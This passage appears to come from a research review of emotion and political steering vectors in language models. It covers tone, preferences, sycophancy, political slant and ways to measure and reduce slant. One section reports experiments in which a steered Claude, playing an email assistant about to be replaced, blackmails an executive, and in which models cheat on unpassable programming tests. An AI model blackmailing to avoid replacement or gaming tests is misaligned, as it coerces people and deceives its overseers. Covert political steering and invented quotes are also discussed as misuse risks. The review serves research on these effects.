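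Sun and colleagues report that all nine of their control directions had almost no effect on behavior. This is puzzling for the three that were random directions within the valence-arousal plane. Every direction in that plane is a mixture of valence and arousal, so most should have produced some of the effects reported for those two axes.

Removal experiments also need matched controls. Khan and colleagues removed the part of each activation that lay in the space spanned by their eight emotion vectors, scaling the removal so that it changed the activations as much as removing a random space did. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing a random space did in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple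 tests. The models seem to rely on these directions slightly when judging sentiment.

### Tone

The best-established effect of emotion steering is on the tone of the text. Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1-8B in 12 directions around the valence-arousal plane, at 45 strengths, on 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored the replies for valence and arousal from 1 to 5. Without steering, replies averaged 3.05 for valence and 3.29 for arousal.

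| Steering at maximum strength | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| toward pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| toward unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| toward high arousal | almost none | +0.50 |
| toward low arousal | almost none | −0.16 |

Steering along the arousal axis doesn't change valence, but steering toward pleasantness raises arousal as much as arousal steering does. The researchers' conclusion that the two axes control separable aspects of tone therefore holds only for arousal steering. Sun and colleagues point out that people's ratings of words show the same link between pleasantness and arousal, so the effect may come from language itself.

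I would not lean on the exact sizes.

 

The maximum steering strength was 0.45. In other tests of the same model at that strength, 84 to 94 percent of replies steered toward negative valence were abnormal text. No human raters checked the scores.

Single emotion vectors have similarly specific effects in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model at strength 0.5 as it completed a sentence beginning "He feels". Each of 12 vectors made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. When the sentence began "I feel", the vectors also made related words more likely, and Claude more often added that it was unsure whether it felt anything.

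### Preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To find out whether emotion vectors affect choices as well as tone, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from formatting tables to helping with a cyberattack. They asked Claude which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They then used the answers to compute an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for each activity.

Activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that more strongly activated "hostile" tended to score lower (r = −0.74). The team then repeated the comparisons with half of the activities steered, adding a vector at strength 0.5 only on the words that described them. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's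 chance of beating an evenly matched one from 50 percent to about 77 percent with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile".

Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed that vector's correlation with preference, measured without steering (r = 0.85, 95 percent interval roughly 0.72 to 0.92). A vector's correlation with preference depended largely on the emotion's valence (r = 0.76), so much of the pattern could come from a single pleasant-unpleasant axis, and the 35 results are not independent confirmations.

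Steering with the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers, even though the vectors correlated with preference about equally well at every layer. A probe would therefore have worked even at layers where adding the vector has little effect.

The main weakness is the steering strength. At 0.5, Claude's description of the fraud no longer mentioned fraud, so some of the Elo gain from steering toward "blissful" may come from Claude no longer identifying the activity correctly. Elo changes at strengths where the descriptions stay accurate are better evidence.

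### Blackmail, cheating and sycophancy

The same team also tested conduct. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognizes the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. These are the rates at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of that in the preference experiment:

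| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| toward "desperate" | 72% |
| away from "desperate" | 0% |
| toward "calm" | 0% |
| away from "calm" | 66% |

Valence can't explain this pattern, since steering toward either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate. A lower rate also doesn't always mean better conduct. With "angry", blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined, because at high strengths the model gave up its leverage by exposing the affair to the whole company. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

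On seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, increasing the steering strength from −0.1 to +0.1 along the "desperate" direction raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 percent. The same increase along "calm" lowered it from about 65 to 10 percent.

These effects may not carry over to much smaller models. *Under Pressure* steered two small models on prompts that offered a shortcut. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8 to 58.7 percent, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 44.8 percent. The effects reversed in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, where "pressure" lowered the probability from 15.8 to 11.8 percent and "calm" raised it to 27.2 percent. The paper used only four prompts, so the reversal could be due to how they were worded.

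Steering Claude toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" also increased its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Steering away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. When steered toward "loving", it called the supposed ability a gift and encouraged the user to paint with intention.

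Sun and colleagues measured sycophancy as the share of multiple-choice answers that matched the user's stated opinion. Lowering arousal in Llama reduced this share from 97 to 84 percent on questions about language research and from 69 to 65 percent on philosophy, with larger changes on political questions. This seems to conflict with the result for "calm" in Claude, but "calm" is pleasant as well as low in arousal, and the two tests measure different things. Steering may also have reduced agreement partly by making the answers more random, since agreement on the language-research questions fell whether the team steered toward pleasant or unpleasant valence. Emotion steering can also change how often models refuse requests.

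### Choices after the steering has stopped

In all the experiments on conduct, steering remains on while the model writes, so it can affect the decision through the words. Berg and Kaiser designed a study to separate the two. A model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and writes a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steer along a valence vector during the visits to one zone only. Then they switch steering off and ask where the model would like to continue. They measure the choice by

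m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

Positive steering made the model favor the steered zone. But it also made the model write more pleasant descriptions, and these were still in its context when it chose. When the researchers had the model reprocess the same transcript without steering, the descriptions alone shifted its choice.

Their second experiment removes this route. The model writes all 12 descriptions without steering. The researchers then run the finished transcript through the model again and steer only on the passages about one zone. The text is identical in every condition. What differs is the model's cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that attention heads look up later. Any effect of steering is therefore

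Δm = m(steered cache) − m(unsteered cache)

In one session with OLMo-2-32B, m rose from 1.78 to 3.53, raising the odds from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The model named the same zone both times, so m can change clearly without changing the choice.

The effect grew with steering strength and, except in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, was robust in all seven models. In the five models where it was robust, the vectors for size, speed and being indoors had smaller effects. The effect reversed when the models were asked which zone to avoid, so steering had not simply made one name more likely. On a measure that combined both questions, the effect was larger than that of all 24 random directions in every model, though in Qwen3-32B only the "avoid" question contributed.

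The vector seems to mark a zone as good or bad for anyone, rather than give the model a memory of having felt good there. In a variation of the experiment, someone called Maya made the visits in the transcripts instead of the model. Applying the vector to her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as applying it to the model's visits had, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models. In a related test, steering shifted predictions for a third person who had never visited either zone at least as much as it shifted the model's own choice.

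Berg and Kaiser compared four training stages of OLMo-2-32B and found that the effect was small both in the base model and after training on example conversations. It emerged mainly when developers trained the model to favor the better of two replies. The valence vectors from all four stages had cosines above 0.995 with one another, so this later training probably taught the model to use a direction it already had.

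The researchers gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cancelled the steering on its next reply. The model used the tool in about 35 percent of rounds under full negative steering, 4 to 5 percent under positive steering and 7 percent under random steering. When it could get positive steering, it did not reliably choose it. The cancellation result is weaker evidence than the zone choices, because the negative steering was active while the model was generating its choice and may have made words such as "reset" more likely.

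### An influence on decisions, or likelier words?

Sun and colleagues call this kind of explanation lexical mediation. Steering makes certain words likelier, and those words then commit the model to a course of action. Some of this must happen whenever steering is on during writing. Part of the added vector can survive in the residual stream until the model scores each token. If we ignore the final rescaling, adding αv there changes the log-odds between tokens A and B by

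α v · (u_A − u_B)

where u_A and u_B are the tokens' output vectors. A change of 1.1 triples the odds. No emotion-like process needs to come in between.

To test their account, Sun and colleagues picked 21 tokens that typically open one kind of reply or its opposite, and held those tokens' scores fixed throughout each reply. Steering changed the rate of the behavior by 18 percentage points with the scores fixed and by 3.5 points otherwise, although they report that fixing the scores made the effect of steering collapse. Fixing the scores without steering also changed the behavior greatly. So the behavior depends on these tokens, but the test doesn't establish that steering works through them. The account also fits their sycophancy results poorly, because there the model picks an option and doesn't need a characteristic opening word.

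Two experiments are hard to explain only by steering making certain words more likely. In Claude's preference test, the model answered with a letter, each pair appeared in both orders, and the team steered only the description of the activity. In Berg and Kaiser's fixed-text test, every visible word was the same across conditions, and steering was off when the model chose. Both results suggest that an emotion vector can influence a model's decisions by changing how it evaluates the thing the vector is applied to. This effect looks more like a judgment about an activity or a place than a mood.

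It is unclear whether steering causes blackmail and cheating directly or through the words it leads the model to write first. Under "desperate" steering in the blackmail scenario, Claude's reasoning was frantic, and writing that it has only minutes left may by itself lead a model to blackmail. In one of the programming tasks, "desperate" steering raised cheating from 30 to 100 percent, but the example transcript shows no clear sign of emotion. Emotional wording is therefore a less likely cause there, though steering could still have favored unemotional words that lead toward a shortcut.

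Berg and Kaiser's method would help determine whether the steered model's blackmail results from its frantic written reasoning or from its hidden activations. Researchers could give the frantic reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model and let it make the decision. If it blackmailed as often as the steered model, the words would be enough to explain the result. They could also take calm reasoning from an unsteered run, steer the model only while it reprocesses that text, and switch steering off before the decision. A higher blackmail rate than in the unsteered run would have to come from the hidden activations.

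## Steering outputs along a political direction

Political steering works the same way as emotion steering, but its effects are harder to score because whether a text seems slanted depends partly on the judge's own political views.

### Essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b continue the words "Regarding [issue], I believe that" for nine issues, including abortion, immigration and climate change. As each model generated text, they added the probe weights of the most predictive attention heads to those heads' outputs, multiplied by the standard deviation of each head's activations and by a strength α. They tried seven strengths, from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative), and varied the number of heads in six steps from 16 to 96. They generated one essay for each combination of model, issue, strength and number of heads, 1,134 in total.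 A strength of 30 shifts the activations by 30 standard deviations only if the probe weights have length 1, so these strengths are not comparable with those in other studies.

GPT-4o rated the political slant of every essay on a seven-point scale. When the team steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between α and conservative slant was 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Each correlation is based on 189 essays, which gives 95 percent intervals of about 0.51 to 0.69, 0.27 to 0.51 and 0.25 to 0.50. The true intervals are wider because essays on the same issue with 64, 80 and 96 steered heads are not independent. Pooling issues with different baseline ratings also lowers the correlations. The average change in rating for each issue would better measure how far steering moves a text.

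Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and weaker on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because people hold a wider range of positions on the first two. On same-sex marriage, Llama contradicted itself at a steering strength of 20, writing first that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

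The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In Llama, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 between steering strength and political slant, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. Yet one of the model's ten best heads for predicting lawmakers' scores is in layer 26, so a head's output can contain a lawmaker's position even if steering such heads does not change what the model argues. Fewer of the steered heads may also have been in the late layers, which would have made the steering weaker there.

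When the steering strength exceeded 30 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40 percent of the texts coherent and comprehensive. Liberal steering produced much longer essays than conservative steering on gun control and climate change. Kim and colleagues think this may reflect different styles of argument, but the short conservative texts could also mean that quality starts to fall at lower strengths. At a strength of 20, for example, Llama's opinion on the 2023 US auto workers' strike was a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary.

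That strike and the passage of a US law on nuclear energy both happened after the cutoff for Llama 2's pretraining data. The team gave the model a list of facts about each event and again found that steering strength correlated with the essays' political slant, at 0.470 and 0.479. With 21 essays per event, these correlations are only barely statistically significant (p is about 0.03), but they suggest that steering does more than retrieve memorized opinions.

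### Carrying the direction to other tasks

*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tested whether the same kind of direction affects tasks other than essay writing. In the first task, a steered model classified 240 policy statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of 40 lawmakers. Llama 2 labeled most of them conservative when steered left and liberal when steered right. Zhang compares this to a shift in the model's own point of view that makes the same statements look further from it.

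| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average label. Zhang interprets a negative correlation as labels moving in the opposite direction to the steering. Under the paper's stated coding (liberal = 2, conservative = −2), that pattern would produce a positive correlation, so the coding and the table do not match, but the models still differ.

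Each correlation uses only seven averages, one per strength, and chance alone would take such a correlation beyond ±0.75 about one time in 20. A correlation also measures how closely the averages follow a straight line, not how much they change. The result for Llama 2 is consistent, but the correlation for Llama 3.1 changes sign with the number of heads. Zhang proposes that Llama 3.1 treats a text's bias and its own position as the same axis, but the effect may just be unstable. Word associations could also explain some of the results. People on the left may use "conservative" as a criticism more often, so a leftward push could make that label more likely without changing how the model evaluates the statement.

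Steering along the direction had much less effect on simulated votes. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, steering shifted Llama 3.1's votes as expected, hardly changed Qwen's, and shifted Llama 2's the wrong way, toward Biden when it was steered right. Zhang suggests that voting depends on representations partly separate from the liberal-conservative direction. The test cannot establish this, because the prompt had already assigned a political side, which steering had to overcome. Asking the question without a persona would be a fairer test.

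In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally. Steering it left added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a statement on transgender rights, and steering it right made the rewrites more conservative and sometimes incoherent. In both cases the model still introduced its rewrites as neutral. Zhang also found that steering right affected bias detection more than steering left did, but steering left produced more fluent rewrites.

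### Invented quotations

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B by moving its residual stream activations at layer 18 along the political direction by 15 to 30 percent of their length. The last layer predicted party best, but a change there would have affected the choice of the next token directly, with no later layers to process it. Tam tested the steering on 150 sentence openings about disputed issues. After "Medicare for All would", steering left produced praise for universal coverage, while steering right produced the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers" in a quotation attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks.

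Tam could find no source for that quotation, or for others that the steered outputs attributed to real politicians, doctors and columnists. The people quoted usually belonged to the side toward which Tam was steering, so the direction seems to affect the choice of sources as well as the arguments. But the model may often produce invented sources after such openings even without steering, in which case steering only affects which side they come from. Removing the direction also produced an apparently invented newspaper byline, and Tam's published examples include no unsteered completions for comparison.

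Tam describes the changes as systematic and predictable, but two of the five political examples do not fit that description. When steered right, the model generated an argument that repealing Obamacare would raise costs for sick people. On enlarging the Supreme Court, it generated text calling the idea a "grave threat" to democracy when steered left and text defending it as constitutional when steered right. Having people rate all 150 completions without knowing the steering direction would show how common such reversals are.

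Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions with no explicit political content. Asked where in the US to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

### Other languages

Gurgurov and colleagues gave the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the surrounding prompt. Larger models generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, and English prompts gave some of the most left-libertarian results. The team tested steering on only one model, Llama 3.1-8B. They computed a difference-of-means direction from English statements and added it to 256 attention heads. This moved the answers as intended for all 11 English wordings, and also worked in Turkish,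 Romanian, Slovenian and French.

Steering often increased the number of unusable answers in languages other than English. At a strength of 25, steering toward liberal positions raised the figure from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish, and steering toward conservative positions raised it from 2.9 to 25.6 in Romanian. The table labels these figures as counts, which would mean that more than half of the Turkish answers were unusable, but the text presents similar figures as percentages. Either way, the steered and unsteered positions are based on different sets of questions, so part of the apparent shift could come from which questions the model stopped answering.

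Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, argue that languages need to be aligned before steering, because a model may represent the same political contrast along different directions in each. They rotate each language's activations to match the English ones as closely as possible, and then apply one shared correction. Its strength at each token is

γ = γ_max (1 − u), with u = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

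where pₖ is the probability of option k and K is the number of options. The purpose is to correct confident answers more than uncertain ones. If K counts every token in a vocabulary of 32,000, however, the formula hardly does this. A model split evenly between two tokens has u = log 2 / log 32,000, or about 0.07, and still gets 93 percent of the full push.

In two 7-billion-parameter models, the researchers report that alignment made answers more consistent across languages than steering each language separately did. They measure success by how much closer a score moves to zero. Steering that made the model agree and disagree at random would also bring the average close to zero, and their quality score, which covers length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, might not detect it. They acknowledge that using English as the reference could also carry an English-language bias into the other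 languages.

### How far a model can be moved

Steering can change a model's answers or make it refuse to answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 126 political prompts. Steering Gemma to the right steadily increased its conservative answers and caused no refusals, while the same kind of steering mostly increased refusals in Llama. The paper attributes the difference to "ideological depth", meaning that Gemma has more political features and can therefore represent both sides. It concludes that a model may refuse because it lacks an ability rather than because of a safety rule.

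Gemma reportedly activates 7.3 times as many political features as Llama, as counted by sparse autoencoders. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes every feature that was active on a political statement, and many of those may represent grammar or general vocabulary. The comparison also uses two separately trained autoencoders, one of which was built for the base version of Llama. Removing a small set of Gemma's political features increased its refusals, which is better evidence if removing equally active nonpolitical features increases refusals less.

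The experiment by Gurgurov and colleagues is also evidence against the idea that Llama is unable to give conservative answers. They steered the same model to conservative answers in English without a single unusable reply, although they used different questions and changed 256 attention heads, whereas Kabir and colleagues steered at one layer. When instructed to answer as a conservative, Llama also refused most often on socially contentious topics, where safety training would be expected to have the most effect.

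Comparisons between left and right depend on how one measures movement. Suppose a model starts at 70 on an economic scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left):

| Push | End point | Distance moved | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| toward 100 | 95 | 25 | 5 |
| toward 0 | 15 | 55 | 15 |

This model moves farther when steered right but ends closer to the target when steered left. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, argue that this difference explains conflicting findings in earlier studies, since most models start left of center. It could also contribute to the asymmetries in other steering studies, so those studies should report both the distance moved and the remaining distance to the target.

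### Instruments for measuring slant

Forced-choice tests such as the Political Compass are easy to run and repeat in many languages, but they measure answers that few users would ask for. The answer format also affects the results. Gurgurov and colleagues cite work by Röttger and co-workers in which two models gave more right-leaning and libertarian answers in open-ended responses than in multiple-choice ones. Refusals can also distort the score. If unanswered questions add nothing to it, a model that refuses most of the test lands near the center and looks moderate.

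Chen and colleagues used real parliamentary motions, so the model's verdicts can be compared with parties' votes, but the model must still give a short verdict on each motion without further context.

Keyword lists can score open-ended text without another model, for example by counting words typical of each side. They can detect framing that a support-or-oppose question misses. Llama supported the nuclear energy law when steered in either direction, but mentioned marginalized communities when steered left and dependence on Russia and China when steered right. But keyword counts don't distinguish endorsing a view from reporting it, and steering can make partisan words more likely without changing the argument. A score based on the words most affected by steering would exaggerate its effect.

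Most recent studies use model judges because they handle context better. Kim and colleagues checked GPT-4o against ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) who rated 21 of Llama's essays. GPT-4o's agreement with their average rating was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, but with only 21 essays the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.8 to 0.96. The sample included no essays by Mistral or Vicuna. High agreement is also easier to reach when some essays are strongly liberal and others strongly conservative, so it does not show that the judge can detect small departures from balance.

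In Zhang's first experiment, steering Llama 2 changed its verdicts on the same statements, so any model judge's own political leaning can affect its scores. Using several judges from different developers would help, as would checking each against politically mixed human raters on texts near the political center. Open-ended essays scored this way are closest to ordinary use, so forced-choice tests are best kept as a second measure.

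### Why zero is not neutral

Keeping a model's score on the political direction at zero does not necessarily make the model neutral. The probes of Kim and colleagues have no constant term, so the score is zero whenever the activation is perpendicular to the vector of probe weights, θ. A score of zero need not correspond to the political center. If a change of format adds a vector c to every activation, every score changes by θ · c, even though the politics of the texts is the same.

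Suppose left-leaning answers in a chat format have an average probe score of 0.1, balanced answers 0.3, and right-leaning answers 0.5. Steering every answer to zero would put them all to the left of the typical left-leaning answer. This could happen in practice, since the probes scored the three models' unsteered essays as slightly conservative, while GPT-4o rated their unsteered statements as liberal. Steering the probe scores to zero would have pushed the models further left.

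Removing the direction altogether has a similar problem, since it sets the score to zero for every text. In Tam's tests, the model then gave a plain biographical description of Bernie Sanders. But it still made the right-leaning claim that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care", and the left-leaning claim that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that political information may occupy several directions, return in later layers, or be spread throughout the model's weights.

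Calibrating on balanced texts in the right format would fix the offset, but deciding which texts are balanced, and therefore where the neutral point lies, is a political and ethical judgment. The midpoint between Democrats and Republicans moves as the parties move, and it differs from the midpoint in Norway or Spain. A direction places a text between two groups of speakers, so a true statement can score as partisan if one party repeats it more often.

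### Options for reducing slant

| Option | What it changes | What it requires | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the direction | nothing in the output | access to activations | an offset, or views the text only reports |
| Steer against the slant | activations during writing | access to activations and a tested strength | refusals, damaged text, slant along other directions |
| Change the prompt | the model's instructions | control of the system prompt | slant in framing, and the model's behavior without the prompt |
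| Train for consistency | the model's weights | weights, training data and a judge | the judge's idea of balance, and changes on other topics |

Monitoring is the least invasive option, but it cannot correct anything by itself. It requires little more computation than one dot product per token. It is most reliable for comparing paired requests, such as one for an argument in favor of gun control and one for an argument against it, because most of the format offset then cancels.

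Steering against a measured slant works immediately and can be switched off for nonpolitical tasks. Its main drawback is the testing it requires, since the right strength varies with the model, language and topic. Steering along a single left-right direction may also change positions that were already balanced. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* reports that its separate directions for four political dimensions can produce responses with a targeted leaning, which could allow narrower corrections.

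Prompting can have a very large effect without any access to activations. Bućan and colleagues gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, 12 political personas of 70 to 250 words each. Each model answered 70 questions ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 responses. The persona explained about 88 percent of the variance in economic positions and 93 percent in social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3 percent of either. The researchers note that they designed the personas to span the political range, which partly guarantees the high figures. They also cite a study by Sakhawat and co-workers that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the test, in which the choice of model explained more than 90 percent of the variance.

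These results show that a system prompt can move a model's multiple-choice answers, but not that an instruction to be neutral removes slant. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that a model can look neutral in each reply and still treat the two sides differently. In their main example, the difference is visible only when two replies are compared. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined a parallel request about Islam, offering narrower criticism instead.

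They therefore trained the open model Qwen3-14B on matched topics, with about 500 prompts each for balanced rhetoric and substantive help. A model trained only for balance can hedge every answer, while one trained only for helpfulness can adopt whatever slant the request contains. For the rhetoric prompts, they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so an evasive answer received a low reward.

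| Model | Balanced rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model also beat the other commercial models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the final test, so the model is less likely to have only learned one judge's preferences. But the helpfulness measure, Helpfulness Consistency, is an average over all replies. A model that always helped one side and never the other would score 50 percent, the same as one that gave everyone partial help. Reporting a separate score for each side would show the difference.

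The training also makes the zero point depend on the judge. For each topic, a model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the highest reward went to replies that Gemini placed midway between them. Treating both sides equally can also conflict with accuracy when the evidence favors one side. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on one political topic changes a model's stance on others, so tests of a retrained model should include topics left out of the training data.

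For someone who controls an open model, it is best to first measure how its responses to paired requests differ, then try a prompt to reduce the difference, and turn to steering or training if it persists. Someone using a closed model can take only the first two steps.

### Misuse and access

People can also use these methods to slant outputs deliberately. Kim and colleagues warn that AI providers could do this without public discussion, and Gurgurov and colleagues call for disclosure whenever a product uses political steering. Invented quotations like those in Tam's study would make slanted outputs more persuasive and could harm the people named.

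Steering requires access to a model's activations. Anyone can get this by downloading an open-weight model, and a small organization can afford the hardware. Tam ran every experiment on a single Nvidia H200 processor, and the final pipeline took a little over 50 hours, including the time spent training 70 autoencoders that steering does not need. Only the developer of a closed model, or someone else who has obtained its weights, can steer it this way, though ordinary customers can still write a partisan system prompt.

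Because prompts are so effective, steering adds little to what a malicious operator can make a model argue, but it makes the bias easier to hide. A biased system prompt is readable text that can leak or that an employee may notice, whereas a steering vector is a list of numbers applied while the model runs. Users of the finished service see neither, but outside testers can still check for bias without access to the model's internals by sending matched requests from both political sides and comparing the replies.

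## Testing whether emotion and political directions are related

An emotion direction and a political direction can be related in three ways, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

| Relation | Measurement | How it can occur alone |
|---|---|---|
| Similar directions | cosine between the two vectors | both vectors include the same topic or style |
| Prediction | score emotional texts with the political probe, or political texts with the emotion vector | the angry texts in the sample happen to be right-wing |
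| Influence | steer along one direction and measure the other in the output | later layers turn a change in emotion into a change in answers |

The first two measurements gave very different results when Khan and colleagues compared emotion with sentiment. They subtracted the average of four unpleasant emotion vectors from the average of four pleasant ones, and compared the result with a direction derived from tweets labeled positive or negative. In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the cosine between the two directions was 0.076, so they were almost perpendicular. Yet a probe given only each tweet's scores along the eight emotion vectors classified 88.7 percent of the tweets correctly, compared with 53.1 percent for a probe given scores along random directions.

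Part of the explanation is that the space spanned by the emotion vectors contained 59 percent of the sentiment direction's squared length. Some mixture of the eight vectors therefore has a cosine of about 0.77 (√0.59) with the sentiment direction, but their simple average is a different mixture. The average also contained a component that accounts for 99.7 percent of the variance in neutral text. Removing this component raised the cosine to 0.717, while the probe's accuracy fell slightly, to 88.0 percent. An emotion vector and a political direction could therefore be related even if the cosine between them were near zero.

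### Putting both vectors in one space

A cosine makes sense only if both vectors come from the same model and the same space. In Llama-2-7b-chat, an emotion vector from the residual stream has 4,096 entries, while a political direction for one attention head has 128. The model's weights give the conversion. In the layer equation that Kim and colleagues use, a matrix Q with 4,096 rows and 128 columns multiplies the head's output before the layer adds it to the stream. Adding the probe weights θ to the head's output therefore adds Qθ to the stream, and the cosine with an emotion vector v from the same layer is

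cos = (Qθ · v) / (‖Qθ‖ ‖v‖)

The conversion can change the angle between two directions. Suppose a head has two outputs, the stream has three entries, and Q turns (1, 0) into (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1, 1). The two directions are perpendicular in the head but 60 degrees apart in the stream, where their cosine is 1/2.

Qθ is the direction in which steering that head pushes the residual stream. A difference of means is more suitable for comparison with an emotion vector. If d is the difference between the head's average outputs for right-wing and left-wing speakers, Qd is that head's contribution to the difference in the stream. Other heads, the feed-forward networks and earlier layers contribute the rest, so a single head may poorly represent the whole difference. Extracting the political direction directly from the residual stream is simpler, as Tam did at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Emotion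 vectors extracted at the same layer could then be compared with it without conversion.

### How large a cosine has to be

The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above chance if it exceeds two standard deviations, 2/√d, or about 0.031 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.10 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, well above this threshold.

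But a cosine of 0.10 is still small. The two directions are about 84 degrees apart, and 1 percent (0.10²) of either vector's squared length lies along the other. Adding a vector of length 1 in the emotion direction moves the activation only 0.1 along the political direction.

The threshold is also too lenient, because activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) explains that high-variance directions dominate cosine similarity and can make vectors look more alike than their meanings are. If two vectors come from the same uneven distribution, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly 1/√(participation ratio). With a participation ratio of 100, this is 0.10, so a cosine of 0.10 would be an ordinary chance result. The Qwen2.5 model in the sentiment study is an extreme case, with 99.7 percent of the variance along one component.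 The difference between two random groups of neutral comments would lie almost entirely along that component, so two such meaningless differences would usually have a cosine close to 1 or −1.

One correction divides out the uneven variance. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a whitened cosine,

cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the earlier example of four texts in which politics and anger were unrelated, the difference of means was (1, 0) for politics and (1, 1) for anger. Their ordinary cosine was 0.71. The inverse covariance matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is 0, so the whitened cosine is 0. More generally, a whitened cosine of zero means that adding the anger vector would not change the score from an unpenalized political regression.

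But whitening requires a good estimate of Σ. The safety-direction study estimated it from 600 activations and added 0.001 to every diagonal entry. Because 600 activations can vary in at most 599 dimensions, the estimated variance in every other dimension is just the added 0.001. Its inverse is 1,000, so dimensions with no data can dominate the result. A study should use many more texts than dimensions, or check that the result barely changes when the added constant changes.

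The most useful baseline is a set of real but unrelated concepts. Researchers could use the same procedure as for the emotions to extract about fifty vectors for contrasts such as indoor versus outdoor or past versus present, then compute the cosine of each with the political direction. These vectors are subject to the same uneven variance and much the same sampling noise as the emotion vectors, so an emotion's cosine is notable only if it is more extreme than nearly all of the baseline cosines.

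Noise also limits how high a cosine can be. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) used recorded speech to extract emotion directions from Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli extracted each emotion's direction twice, once from each half of a group of ten speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other. When the directions came from the same speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity was due to the shared voices.

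The equivalent risk for text is that both directions are computed from writing by the same authors or on the same topics. If a political direction and an anger vector both come from tweets by members of Congress, part of their cosine similarity may reflect who wrote the angry tweets.

### The nearest published measurement

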